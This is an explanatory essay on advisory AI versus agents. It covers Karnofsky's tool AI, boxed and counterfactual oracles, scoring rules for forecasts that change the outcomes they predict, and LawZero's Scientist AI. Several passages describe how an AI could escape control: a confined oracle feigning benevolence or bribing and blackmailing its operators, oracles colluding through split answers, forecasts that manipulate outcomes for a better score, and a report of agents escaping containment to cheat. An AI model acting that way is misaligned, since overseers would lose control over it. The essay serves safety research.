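# Advisory AI That Does Not Seek Control, and Whether It Would Last Under Competition

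## What separates an adviser from an agent

Advisory AI gives people information or proposals, and they decide whether to act on them. A route planner on a phone is a familiar example. Some researchers want developers to keep far more capable systems in the same role. These would forecast, answer scientific questions, teach or mediate disputes, perhaps better than any human expert, but would never pursue aims of their own. The alternative is an AI agent, which chooses and carries out actions to bring about particular outcomes. Leading AI companies are putting a growing share of their effort into agents. The case for advisers rests largely on the fear that people could lose control of very capable agents.

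Suppose a city wants shorter journeys. One system reads road sensor records, computes the effect of several thousand timing plans for the traffic lights, and shows the city's engineers the best ten, with the predicted delay in each district. The engineers see that the top plan sends lorries past a school, so they pick the fourth. A second system runs the same computation and loads the top plan straight into the lights, and lorries go past the school until somebody complains. Even if the two systems agree on every prediction, only the first lets the engineers choose which plan to use.

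### Calculate, then show or do

The best-known statement of this difference is in Karnofsky (2012). *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* explained why GiveWell, the charity evaluator Karnofsky then co-directed, would not recommend donations to the institute, a small group that hoped to work out safe goals for a superintelligent AI. Karnofsky doubted that anyone could. He put the chance of a terrible outcome above 90%, even if a hundred of the world's best-qualified people had checked the goals and found no flaw. He thought software that never acts on a goal would be much safer, and he criticized the institute for ignoring this option.

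He described both kinds of software as sets of instructions with the same first step, which is to calculate which action A would maximise some parameter P, given an existing data set D. In the city, P is the time saved, D is the sensor records and A is a timing plan. A tool's second step is to summarise the calculation for the user, including what A is, what it would probably cause along the way, and which other actions would also give a high P. An agent's second step is "Execute Action A."

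Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps. The program scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. The driver can change the settings, print the route or ignore it. He conceded that an observer could invent a quantity that the program behaves as if it were maximising, but no such quantity drives it, so nothing would lead it to trick the driver. He also pointed to Watson, the question-answering system that ran as an agent on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. The same software could instead list its top candidate answers with a score beside each.

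Karnofsky distinguished this "tool mode" from the Oracle AI that other writers had discussed, meaning an AI restricted to answering questions. He took them to be describing an agent with its own goals that people would try to confine, whereas a tool in his sense has no goals.

The essay *Tools versus agents* applies the two-step instructions to a harder request, "prevent human suffering". The first step, calculation, might produce one plan that kills all humans and another that cures all diseases and makes everyone young and immortal. Both plans score very well if the calculation measures only suffering. If the second step is to execute the top-ranked plan, the outcome depends on which one ranks first. A person can reject the massacre if the second step only displays the plans, but this protection depends on how well the person can spot problems. Hardly anyone would spot a ruinous side effect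 on page thirty of an engineering plan, though "kill all humans" is obvious on a list of two.

Karnofsky's argument also depends on the two steps being separable, so that a programmer can replace the instruction to execute with one to display. In 2012 he believed this was true of nearly all software, but four years later he was less sure. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*, he wrote that newer training methods might make an effective agent much easier to build than an effective tool, and that they made it extremely hard to see how a program reaches its results. He still saw some potential in tools, but a greater risk that they would prove infeasible.

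If a neural network produces the traffic office's plans, it may well produce the summary too, and training will have shaped both. If that training favoured whatever outputs led to some result, the friendly summary on the screen could help bring about that result as well as a direct command to the lights would. Deleting "execute" from the surrounding code would not rule this out, so a definition of agency also has to cover what happens inside the system.

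### Three properties

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) defines agency by three properties, each a matter of degree. The definition is part of its proposal for Scientist AI, a predictor that has no preference about the effects of its predictions. Intelligence is the ability to acquire and use knowledge, which includes reasoning. Affordances are the actions open to a system, such as printing text or moving money. The paper's example of intelligence without affordances is a person with locked-in syndrome, who can think but cannot act. Goal-directedness is the tendency to prefer some outcomes in the world to others and to select outputs accordingly.

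The two traffic systems are equally intelligent but differ in affordances, since one displays advice on a screen and the other controls the lights. Whether either is goal-directed depends on how its developers trained it, and nobody could tell this by watching the screen.

Bengio and colleagues use symmetry to define goal-directedness precisely. Before anyone takes a side, a white win and a black win are just two ways for a chess game to end. A chess program breaks this symmetry because it prefers its own win. In general, a goal-directed system favours one outcome over another when all else is equal, and this preference is arbitrary in that the system could equally have had the opposite one.

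Their second example is a classifier, a program that assigns cases to categories. Suppose one predicts whether a junction will jam in the next hour. The ordinary way to train it is to penalise it by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. If jams follow a certain sensor pattern with frequency p, the average penalty for predicting probability q is

−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q),

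and this is smallest at q = p. The best the classifier can do is report the frequency in the data, and nobody has had to decide whether jams are good or bad. Now let the developer count every jam twice. The first term doubles, and the minimum moves to q = 2p/(1 + p). Where jams follow the pattern 20% of the time, the best-scoring prediction is now 33%. The evidence has not changed. The extra 13 points come from the developer's decision to treat one category as more important, and Bengio and colleagues count that as a preference.

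The lopsided classifier has a preference only in a weak sense. It overstates the risk of jams, but nothing in its training rewards it for causing them. So the symmetry test catches two different faults, slanted reports and attempts to steer the world, and people fear the second. The test is still useful to developers, who can check whether a training objective makes the best answer depend on the evidence alone or also on someone's choice of what to favour.

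### Where a language model's aims come from

Current chatbots start as base models, which are language models trained only to predict text. Given the opening of a document, a base model outputs probabilities for what comes next. Bengio and colleagues group base models with plain classifiers, as systems that match their data and have no preferences.

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for the results of its outputs. A person or a program scores each output, and the training procedure adjusts the network to make high-scoring outputs more likely. This breaks the symmetry because someone has to decide what earns a high score. Developers commonly use human ratings as the reward when they turn a base model into an assistant.

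A scaffold is ordinary code that controls what a model is asked and what is done with its answers. Willison (2025), a programmer and blogger, heard Hannah Moran of the AI company Anthropic give a working definition of agents as "models using tools in a loop", which amounts to a model plus a scaffold. As Bengio and colleagues point out, a scaffold can put even a base model to work on a goal. The code could write into the prompt that a chief engineer wants shorter journeys whatever the consequences, and ask for the engineer's next order. The model predicts an order, the code sends it to the traffic lights, and the results go into the next prompt. The loop as a whole pursues shorter journeys, even though the base model is still only predicting text.

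Bengio and colleagues have a further worry about base models that fits a little awkwardly with their classification. The training text was written by people, who have goals. A prompt can evoke a character who wants freedom or survival and would lie to get it, and a good predictor will continue that character faithfully. Calling the predictor free of goals therefore gives no assurance about the characters whose words it can supply.

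### Why aims are the worry

An instrumental goal is an aim, such as staying switched on or gaining resources, that helps with almost any other aim. Suppose training has left the second traffic system with a real preference for short journeys over the coming year. If the engineers switch it off in March, journeys will probably get longer. Staying on therefore serves the preference, even though no developer programmed the system to avoid being switched off. More sensors would also help, as would authority over the next city's lights.

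A system with a goal has reason to protect itself and that goal, though a weak system would never work this out or could do nothing about it. Bengio and colleagues are concerned with systems that surpass people. Such a system might find that the best way to keep its goal is to hide it from the engineers. Changing the goal does not obviously help, because survival and resources serve harmless goals about as well as vicious ones. Advisers appeal to people because, if a system prefers no outcome, survival is of no use to it, and its designers do not have to find a goal that would be safe for a system cleverer than they are to pursue.

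Bengio and colleagues argue more generally that the dangers they describe require all three properties, so eliminating any one of them would mitigate most kinds of loss-of-control risk.

Limiting intelligence produces a narrow system, such as one that only drives a car. The Scientist AI proposal suggests that such systems might be safe to run even as agents, though several might collude. Limiting affordances is harder than it sounds, because even a program sealed off from every network affects the operators who read its output. Internet access alone gives a system a lot of power, since the head of an organisation could now do the whole job remotely. Eliminating goals leaves a system that knows a great deal but does not try to bring about any outcome. The proposal is to eliminate Scientist AI's goals and also restrict its affordances to reporting probabilities, on the ordinary engineering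 principle that one safeguard may fail.

The claim is argued from definitions and has no experimental support. It also covers only the loss of control to a machine. As Bengio and colleagues acknowledge, a person with bad intentions can still ask a goal-free predictor how to build a weapon. All three properties come in degrees, so a developer still has to find out how much one of them must be reduced to remove the danger. For example, if a slight preference survives training in a very capable system, the argument does not establish whether it is slight enough to be safe.

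### Is the line real?

Part of the disagreement is about words. *Agents, Tools, and Simulators* (2025) observes that technology companies tend to describe AI as a tool, while people who warn of catastrophe tend to describe it as an agent. Both words have several meanings. The law article *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2026) opens with two definitions of an agent. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig define a rational agent as one that selects the action it expects to maximise its performance measure. In common law, an agent acts for another person, the principal, who keeps a right of control. A good agent in the legal sense serves somebody else's purposes, so it is close to what most people mean by a tool.

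Some AI developers reason this way. *What Is Anthropic?* collects a 2026 argument over whether OpenAI's models are tools, in which OpenAI's Aidan McLaughlin explained that by "tool" he meant only "something that does not refuse man". A reply to the post denies any dichotomy between tools and agents, because "an agent is a tool of its principal", and holds that even a superintelligent AI could be a "machine of faithful obedience". The phrase echoes the 2025 essay *Machines of Faithful Obedience*, which assumes without argument that developers can build AI that follows the words and intent of its instructions.

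An obedient agent may be worth having, but it is a different proposal from an adviser. The second traffic system could obey every order from the city and would still rank outcomes and act on the ranking. Its safety would depend on the obedience being real and surviving further training, which is the problem advisers are supposed to avoid. McLaughlin uses "tool" to describe whom a system serves, while Karnofsky uses it to describe a system that displays its conclusions and has no wants.

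Margaryan (2025) draws the boundary differently in *AI is not an agent*. Responding to the historian Yuval Harari, who called AI an agent rather than a tool, Margaryan argues that agency requires forethought, intention and the capacity for self-reflection, which machines currently lack. That may be right about human agency, but it doesn't help the city, because by this standard even the system that runs all the lights unaided is a tool.

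A more serious objection is that giving an answer is also an act. Commenters raised this immediately in the discussion under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. One granted that driving directions are harmless, but argued that the great benefits of a superhuman planner would come from big, complicated plans that people follow without really understanding them. People could then carry out a takeover without knowing it. Another commenter accepted that tools might be somewhat safer but doubted that a safe one would be much easier to specify, because a mistake in the underlying mathematics does damage whatever the designers call the system.

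This objection is right that a system has some affordances as long as anybody reads its answers. How much that matters depends on whether anything selects the answers for their effects. A planner without aims produces bad plans only by mistake, and a second planner or a careful engineer has a fair chance of catching them. A planner with an aim could favour the bad plans that engineers would miss. So the screen protects the city mainly when the system behind it has no aims, and even then only while the engineers judge the plans themselves instead of carrying out whichever ranks first.

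### Two ways to lose an adviser

The traffic office could start with a true adviser and lose it through retraining. Suppose the supplier retrains the planner every month and rewards it for plans that were followed by shorter journey times. The screen looks the same and the engineers still choose the plan. But training now favours whatever display leads to shorter journeys, including any wording that makes the engineers more likely to pick a particular plan. The system has begun to acquire an aim, even though its role is still advisory.

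Now imagine that the engineers have approved the planner's first choice two hundred days in a row, and one of them writes a short script that loads it automatically. The planner's network is unchanged, but the city is now running an agent. Bengio and colleagues expect this kind of conversion, in which a user repeatedly asks a non-agentic system what an agent would do to reach some goal, and external code carries out the answers.

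Advisory AI therefore has to be stable in two senses. The trained system has to stay free of aims, which depends on training objectives and what networks learn from them. People also have to keep building and using the system as an adviser, which depends on money, convenience and law. In 2012, Karnofsky responded to people who doubted this second kind of stability because they expected a race for power to favour agents. He answered that the remedy was security against reckless launches. *What Is Anthropic?* says more bluntly that the first thing people would do with a tool AI is turn it into an agent, because an agent is more useful.

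The engineer could still write the script even if the planner were proven to have no aims, and a law against the script would not prevent the monthly retraining. The two failures can also reinforce each other, because once the script is running, new results come in every day and the supplier has an obvious reason to start training on them.

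## Oracles that answer questions without gaining from the answer

According to the reading-group post *Superintelligence 15*, Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) treats oracles, which only answer questions, as one of several "castes" that very capable AI might come in. The obvious way to make an oracle safe is to put it in a box, meaning a computer with a screen but no network connection or machinery. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) analyses several methods of control and finds that even this narrow approach presents considerable challenges.

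Even a confined oracle can influence the people who read its answers. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) assumes a perfect box and still describes several ways out. A skilled enough oracle might feign benevolence, bribe or blackmail its operators, or give answers whose side effects eventually lead to its release. The paper also mentions informal games in which one person played the oracle and tried to talk another into opening the box. The oracle's player won surprisingly often. These games are weak evidence about how machines would behave, but they give some reason to doubt that human guards would keep the box closed.

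These escapes require an oracle that has something to gain by getting out, and it isn't obvious where that incentive would come from if nobody gave the system an aim. According to *Superintelligence 16*, Bostrom's answer is that a strong enough search process is more or less a goal. An oracle that searches millions of possible answers for the one with the highest score will find whatever raises the score, including methods its designers never thought of. Even accuracy, which looks like the safest score to choose, can reward an oracle for influencing the world, because a forecaster can become more accurate by making the world easier to predict as well as by learning more about it. It can do this without escaping.

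### Forecasts that change the odds

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a score. Statisticians call the rule proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. The logarithmic penalty described earlier for the junction classifier is strictly proper. So is squared error, which gives a forecast of probability p a penalty of (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it does not. Strictly proper rules therefore seem to give developers what they need to build an honest oracle.

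The guarantee assumes that neither the forecaster nor the person who wants the forecast can influence the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out that McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in 1956. A forecast of rain meets the condition, but a forecast that a bank may fail does not, because depositors who read it will withdraw their money, which can make the bank fail. A forecast like this, which changes the chance of the event it forecasts, is called a performative prediction.

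It takes some care to define an honest forecast in this situation. Let Q(y | x) be the probability that a predictor gives to an event y in circumstances x, and let do(release q) mean that somebody actually publishes the number q. An honest published forecast then satisfies

q = Q(y | x, do(release q)).

In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) call a forecast a fixed point if it still matches the predictor's belief once readers have reacted to it. They use this as their standard of honesty.

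The equation may have no solution. Suppose a troubled bank has a 40% risk of failure without a rescue and a 2% risk with one, and the central bank rescues it whenever the published forecast reaches 30%. Any forecast below 30% is too low, and any forecast of 30% or more is too high. This example depends on the sudden jump in risk at 30%. If the risk varies continuously with the forecast, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees at least one solution.

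There can also be several self-consistent predictions. Oesterheld and colleagues give an example of a bank run in which 10%, 60% and 90% all qualify. Whichever one a newspaper prints will be the true risk after its readers have reacted. An instruction to be honest doesn't determine which one to print, though the choice matters a great deal to depositors.

### How accuracy can ruin a bank

Suppose a bank fails with probability 0.05 + 0.9p when the published forecast is p. A few values show how much an oracle scored on squared error could gain.

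| Published forecast | Chance that the bank fails | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 23% | 0.178 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 77% | 0.178 |
| 1 | 95% | 0.05 |

The only self-consistent forecast is 0.5, and it gets the worst expected score, because the expected squared error is 0.05 + 0.8p(1 − p), which peaks at p = 0.5. A score-seeker, meaning a system that picks the forecast with the best expected score after accounting for its own influence on the outcome, would choose 0 or 1. It would be indifferent between them, even though a forecast of 1 makes the bank almost certain to fail.

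If the bank is slightly weaker, the two forecasts no longer tie, and the more harmful one scores better. When the chance of failure is 0.07 + 0.9p, where p is the forecast, a forecast of 0 has an expected error of 0.07 and a forecast of 1 has an expected error of 0.03. The honest forecast would be 0.7, because the chance of failure would then also be 0.7. The score-seeker instead forecasts certain failure, and the bank then fails 97% of the time.

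An auditor would have trouble noticing this. Suppose the oracle gives a hundred of these weaker banks a failure probability of 1, and about 97 of them fail. Its forecasts are accurate to within three percentage points, but the record doesn't show how many banks would have survived if the newspaper had printed a different number, or nothing. So a good track record is poor evidence of honesty when a forecaster has a lot of influence, because its forecasts help cause the outcomes they predict.

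Readers can't easily protect themselves either. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) makes this point about share prices. Everyone would prefer the price to rise, but each person who hears that it will fall is still better off selling. Depositors who hear a forecast of a bank run are in the same position. They may all understand that the forecast is causing the run, but each is still better off withdrawing their money.

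Hubinger and colleagues expect the same pull in much larger forecasts, where it would favour stable, easily predicted worlds. They note that living people are harder to predict than dead ones. People would refuse to carry out a plan that openly led to disaster, but this only means the predictable future must also look good to them. Hubinger and colleagues doubt that people can judge complicated futures well.

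Training would not necessarily produce a score-seeker. A language model that learns from old text has never influenced its training data, so, as Hubinger and colleagues note, training neither rewards nor penalises it for taking its own influence into account. One reason to expect a harmless oracle is that it is simpler. A score-seeker needs an ordinary predictor to work out how accurate each possible forecast would be, plus a search over those forecasts, while a harmless oracle reports the predictor's estimate directly. That argument is much weaker if the developer trains several oracles, publishes all their forecasts for a year and keeps the one with the best record. The forecasts of 0 and 1 would win that contest even if none of the oracles understood why.

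### Better scoring rules

For squared error, it is possible to see exactly where honesty breaks down. Let f(p) be the chance of failure after the newspaper publishes p, and f′(p) the rate at which that chance rises with p. As the forecast rises, the expected penalty changes at the rate

2(p − f(p)) + f′(p)(1 − 2p).

The first term is the usual incentive to be honest, and it is zero at a self-consistent forecast. The second term is what the oracle gains or loses by changing the bank's fate. For the weaker bank, the second term is −0.36 at the honest forecast of 0.7, so the oracle can reduce its penalty by forecasting above 0.7. For the original bank, both terms are zero at 0.5, but only because the example is symmetrical, and the penalty is highest there.

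Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no strictly proper scoring rule escapes this problem in general. For any such rule and any forecast that gives every outcome some chance, there is a world in which that forecast is the only self-consistent one but another scores better. This is true even if the world dampens the forecaster's influence. The problem is also common. If the world's response is a smooth random function, then under mild conditions there is zero probability that any forecast short of certainty is both self-consistent and best-scoring.

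They also limit how far the best-scoring forecast can be from the true probability. With squared error and two outcomes, the gap is at most the strength of the forecast's influence on the outcome times the forecast's distance from one-half. If moving the forecast by ten points moves the risk by at most one point, the gap is at most five points. This is useful for questions on which a published answer has little effect. For the bank, the bound is 45 points, but the actual gap is only five. In their simulations, too, the error eventually shrinks as influence grows, because the forecast makes itself true. The bound applies to misreporting and does not cover the run, which causes most of the harm to the bank's depositors.

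When a question has two possible outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues show that a carefully chosen scoring rule can bring the best-scoring forecast as close to honesty as the designer likes. But the rule penalizes misreports very unevenly, and they prove that every rule with this kind of guarantee does the same. If influence is as strong as the original bank's and the permitted error is 0.01 on their distance measure, their formula penalizes a small misreport near two-thirds about 40,000 times as heavily as the same misreport near one-half. A model trained on such a score might learn very little about probabilities near one-half.

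Such a rule also favours some self-consistent forecasts over others. In the bank run, where forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all self-consistent, it would favour either the lowest or the highest.

This remedy fails when there is a third possible outcome, such as a takeover by a competitor. No proper scoring rule can then make the error arbitrarily small, and when the forecaster's influence is small, the best available bound on the error grows at least in proportion to that influence. Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated 948 random worlds with five outcomes each, scoring forecasts by squared error. On average, the best-scoring forecast was 0.10 away from the true probabilities and 0.15 away from the honest forecast, measured as straight-line distances between lists of probabilities. These are toy worlds with linear responses, so the figures are a poor guide to the size of errors in a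 real market.

Other work changes what the oracle reports or what the user can check. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) adds audits to a model with two outcomes and constructs a simple class of scoring rules that discourages manipulation. Oesterheld and colleagues note that this analysis covers only particular forms of influence.

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* extends scoring rules to conditional forecasts. For example, an oracle could give a separate probability of failure for each possible level of withdrawals. If the newspaper affects the bank only through withdrawals, what it prints doesn't change those probabilities, so an accurate answer always exists. An ordinary scoring rule could still reward the oracle for provoking a level of withdrawals at which failure is nearly certain.

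The most promising change is to the training procedure. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest holding the world's response fixed while adjusting the forecast, and then repeating. If the first forecast for the original bank is 0.2, the true risk turns out to be 0.23. The next forecast is therefore 0.23, which raises the risk to 0.257. The forecasts climb towards 0.5 and settle there, where the forecast matches the true risk. The procedure never rewards a forecast for changing the risk.

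The result may still be bad. The bank now faces a 50% risk because an honest procedure kept raising its forecast to account for the forecast's own effects. In the example with three solutions, a first forecast below 60% leads to 10%, and one above 60% leads to 90%, so the bank's future depends on an arbitrary starting point. That is better than having an oracle choose the outcome that suits it, but the depositors might reasonably want someone to choose the outcome rather than leave it to the starting point.

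### The counterfactual oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke avoid self-fulfilling forecasts by scoring only the answers that no person sees. They assume a worst case in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, seeks reward, and has at least one possible answer that would get it released and earn it the maximum reward. Their counterfactual oracle is meant to be safe even then.

1. People ask about something they can measure later, such as whether the bank fails this year.
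2. The oracle produces its answer, which nobody has read yet.
3. A random device decides whether to hide the answer. It does so with some small probability, and Armstrong and O'Rourke call this an erasure.
4. If there is no erasure, the operators shut the oracle down with a reward of zero, and only then read the answer.
5. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system waits for the outcome, scores the answer with a proper scoring rule and pays the reward.

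The reward is I × S(F, o), where o is the answer, F is the quantity in question, S is the score, and I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. An answer that persuades its readers to open the box gets no reward, because the oracle's episode ends before anyone reads it. The oracle can gain only when nobody reads the answer. The outcome then cannot depend on the answer, so the guarantee for proper scoring rules applies again.

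*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents such an oracle with two copies of the world. People read the answer in only one copy, and the reward depends only on the other, so no arrow leads from the published answer to the reward.

Suppose the original bank has a 20% risk of failure when the newspaper prints no forecast. This is higher than the 5% risk after a forecast of zero, because that forecast reassures depositors more than no forecast does. The counterfactual oracle answers 20%. When the newspaper prints this, some depositors take fright and the true risk rises to 23%. The oracle answered its question correctly, but that question was about a world in which nobody read the answer. If the editor corrected the figure to 23%, the risk would rise to 25.7%, and further corrections would again push it towards 50%.

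Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated the gap with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. Without a published forecast, the companies earned from 0 to 25. With one, a company earned 70% of its original profit plus 60% of the forecast. So a company that would have made 6 made 7.8 after a forecast of 6. The self-consistent forecast for that company would have been 10.5, even further from 6. The network learned only from episodes in which its forecast was erased. Its error fell to zero on those episodes but not on the published forecasts. The experiment shows that the training works as designed, but the network was far too simple to attempt manipulation, so it doesn't test the claim about a superintelligent oracle.

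How much the gap matters depends on why someone asked. A regulator deciding whether to step in may want to know the risk if no warning is given. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) similarly notes that people who ask about future dangers hope to prove the warning false by acting on it. But a depositor who has read the forecast and is deciding whether to withdraw savings needs to know the risk now that the forecast has been read.

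The design also learns slowly. If the device erases one answer in a hundred, the developer needs about 100,000 questions to collect 1,000 scored answers, and questions about next year take a year to score. A higher erasure rate speeds up learning, but users lose more answers. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes a version in which erasures happen only inside the system's planning model, so nobody has to hide real answers. The forecasts then depend on how well that model represents a world where nobody reads the answer, which the developer never observes.

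Some useful questions can be asked only if people make awkward commitments. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The answer is meaningful only if doctors would test the treatment after an erasure, without having seen the oracle's answer. That may be acceptable for a harmless pill, but it is harder to justify for an expensive or dangerous plan, which is when people most want advice.

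The protection also weakens if people can get a forecast elsewhere during the hidden episode. Suppose an erasure hides the bank forecast and the newspaper asks a second oracle. The first oracle is then scored in a world where depositors have read the second oracle's forecast, so it is no longer predicting a world without forecasts. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore forbid repeating a question after an erasure. The automatic scorer must also resist tampering, and the reward must cover only a single episode. If the reward also depended on later episodes, an oracle could gain by giving a less accurate answer now that changes which questions it is asked later.

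### Answers from a short list

Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, lets people read every answer but allows only answers from a short list, in the extreme case just "yes" and "no". A superintelligent system could perhaps persuade an operator to release it by writing a page of text, but it is hard to see how it could do that with one word. For longer answers, the designers have to keep the oracle below the length of the shortest message that could do harm, which they must estimate with no obvious way to check the result.

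The list can make vague questions answerable. Suppose a funder has a list of research projects and wants to know which would succeed. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest funding the oracle's choice along with another project picked at random, then rewarding the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out. The funder can judge this entirely subjectively. This kind of reward gives the oracle an aim, as it did the traffic planner when its supplier retrained it on journey times. Armstrong and O'Rourke accept this and rely on the list to keep the oracle harmless. Of the three properties, they restrict affordances and leave goal-directedness in place.

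Restricting the oracle to a short list of answers does not protect the bank. Even a one-bit answer can start a run, and an oracle that may answer only "fails" or "survives" is choosing between forecasts of 1 and 0, the two forecasts that an oracle seeking a high score prefers.

Armstrong and O'Rourke recognise this problem and recommend questions that are "top answer preserving", meaning that the best answer is the same whether or not people read it. The bank question does not meet this condition. If nobody reads the answer, the best one is "survives", which is right 80% of the time, but once people read the answer, "fails" is right just as often as "survives". To check the condition, the user has to know roughly how people will react, which for a new kind of question may be as hard to forecast as the outcome.

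Several safe answers can also combine into a dangerous one. Suppose the designers trust messages of up to five bits, which allow 32 answers, but the question has 1,024 possible answers. They might ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. This is fine if they can verify the first half before they run the second oracle. But if they can only score the two halves together, each oracle may do better by supplying half of a harmful message that gets both oracles released. A single oracle rewarded across several questions could do the same. Low-bandwidth oracles therefore suit problems that divide into small parts, where people can check each part before moving to the next.

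### Predicting a world with other AIs in it

Language models can give much richer answers than a probability or a word from a list. Hubinger and colleagues propose to get such answers by conditioning, in which the user supposes that a certain text exists and the model predicts how it continues. For example, a regulator might supply the title page of a report, dated next year, that describes a complete cure for bank runs, and the model would write the rest. Even if the model has no aims, the report's predicted author may have some, as may the characters that a base model can voice.

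The better the requested text, the more likely the model is to predict that an AI wrote it. Hubinger and colleagues compare this to an exceptionally strong game of chess, which outstanding humans would have played in 1990 but machines would almost certainly have played by 2022. They also report that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 ended an article about the future of AI with the line "This article was written by an AI writer." They acknowledge that the line could come from the model's further training rather than from a prediction about the author.

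They fear that a model asked for something beyond human ability will output its prediction of what a hostile superintelligence would publish to manipulate the person asking. This could happen even if no such superintelligence exists, as long as the model assigns the highest probability to one being the source of such an unlikely text.

Suppose the model assigns a one in 1,000 chance that a hostile superintelligence already exists in secret, and treats it as certain that this AI would fake the report. If humans had one chance in ten of writing the report, the predicted author would be the hostile AI about 1% of the time. If humans had one chance in 100,000, the figure would be 99%. That result depends heavily on the assumption about faking. If the hidden AI had only a one in 1,000 chance of producing this particular report, the 99% would fall to about 9%. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge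 that a lower chance of faking weakens the effect, but they give no way to measure it.

They consider several remedies. Users could ask only about the near future, or describe a world in which some disaster has destroyed the chip factories and held AI back. Developers could remove AI-written text from the training data, though a hostile AI might get humans to write what it wanted. Users could split the work into many modest requests, but if each request independently has a chance p of a hostile author, they should expect to encounter such an author after about 1/p requests. Requiring a machine-checked proof would limit what an author could slip in, but most of the advice people want can't be written that way. The remedy that requires the fewest assumptions is to ask for less, and only for what some group of humans could plausibly have written.

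This limits what such an adviser could offer, but Hubinger and colleagues still consider careful conditioning the safest known way to get human-level and slightly superhuman work out of language models. They don't expect it to work for arbitrarily capable models. They also concede that asking about the future is fairly safe if hostile AI is unlikely to appear, but that the predictor becomes dangerous if hostile AI is likely, which is when people most need its help.

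Other AIs are also a problem for the counterfactual oracle. Suppose the newspaper hides the bank forecast, but a trading firm's AI works it out and traders act on it. The hidden forecast then affects the bank through the AI's copy. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that hiding a predictor's own output is not enough, and that the predicted world should contain no powerful AI at all. A forecast of such a world might help with a question in mathematics or medicine, but it is much less useful to a regulator whose banks deal with trading programs every day.

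Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, try to separate who wrote a text from whether it is true. Their Scientist AI learns from data that label most sources as somebody's claims, so people can ask it how likely a cure for bank runs is to work instead of asking for the report that would describe the cure. They also want the predictor to forecast the effects of its own published answers without having a stake in them, so somebody still has to choose when several forecasts are self-consistent. They describe earlier oracle research as trying to contain a superintelligence that had already formed, and they propose to train the system inside the box so that it is very unlikely to develop preferences.

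## Scientist AI: a predictor trained without a stake in outcomes

Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist who helped develop modern neural networks, launched the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 to build Scientist AI. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero started with $40 million from philanthropic backers.

Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* describes agents that escaped their containment in 2026 to cheat on assigned tasks. Bengio and his colleagues blame unwanted goals in AI on training systems to imitate human writing and rewarding them for results. Scientist AI's training avoids the first by relabeling human writing so that the system learns to explain it instead of imitating it. It avoids the second by never rewarding the system for what its answers bring about.

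In 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed a system with a world model and an inference machine. The world model would generate theories of cause and effect and weigh them by how well they explained the data. The inference machine would answer questions by averaging over those theories. In their 2026 paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, a Predictor assigns probabilities to statements, an Explainer suggests hidden causes, and a scaffold of ordinary code controls what users see. The 2025 plan contained no equations, but the 2026 paper states the training conditions mathematically and proves a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor.

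### One sentence through the pipeline

Suppose a bank's website announces in March, "We can meet every withdrawal." An ordinary language model would learn to predict those words and so get better at writing what banks write. The Scientist AI pipeline first rewrites the announcement as "The bank's website stated in March: We can meet every withdrawal," which is true even if the bank is nearly broke.

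Bengio and colleagues call this step epistemic contextualization. It sorts every record into two kinds. Factual observations are direct measurements, the outputs of executed programs, and proven statements. Communication acts record that a particular source said something, with the date and place. Most human writing is of the second kind, including text that makes no claim, such as "Hello!" In the paper's example, the Flat Earth Society states that the Earth constantly accelerates upward. The dataset would record that the society said this, and the Predictor would have to infer whether it is true.

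The truth of the bank's claim therefore becomes a latent variable, something that never appears directly in the data but helps to explain it. The Predictor estimates the probability that the claim is true. Training pushes this estimate towards the Bayesian posterior, which is the probability reached by updating a prior belief on all the evidence.

For example, suppose that 5% of banks like this one could not meet every withdrawal. If 80% of these weak banks would publish such a reassuring sentence, and so would 90% of sound ones, then reading the sentence lowers the chance that the bank is weak only slightly, from 5% to about 4.5%. If the dataset also shows that the bank pays unusually high interest, which 60% of weak banks do and only 10% of sound ones, that chance rises to 22%. A real Predictor would have to learn these percentages from its data.

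The Explainer is a second trained model that proposes latent statements. It must include the claim itself, "the bank can meet every withdrawal", as a possible cause of the announcement. It might also propose that the bank's bonds have lost a fifth of their value, or that its managers fear a run. The Predictor then estimates how likely each statement is and what would follow from it. If there is a 30% chance that the bonds have lost value, and the bank is weak with probability 50% in that case and 10% otherwise, the overall probability that the bank is weak is again 22%. The Predictor can also answer in a single quick pass, but Bengio and colleagues expect the slower method to be more coherent. A user can read the proposed statements as an explanation. The Explainer supplies no probabilities, so it can't make a conclusion more likely just by wording an argument well.

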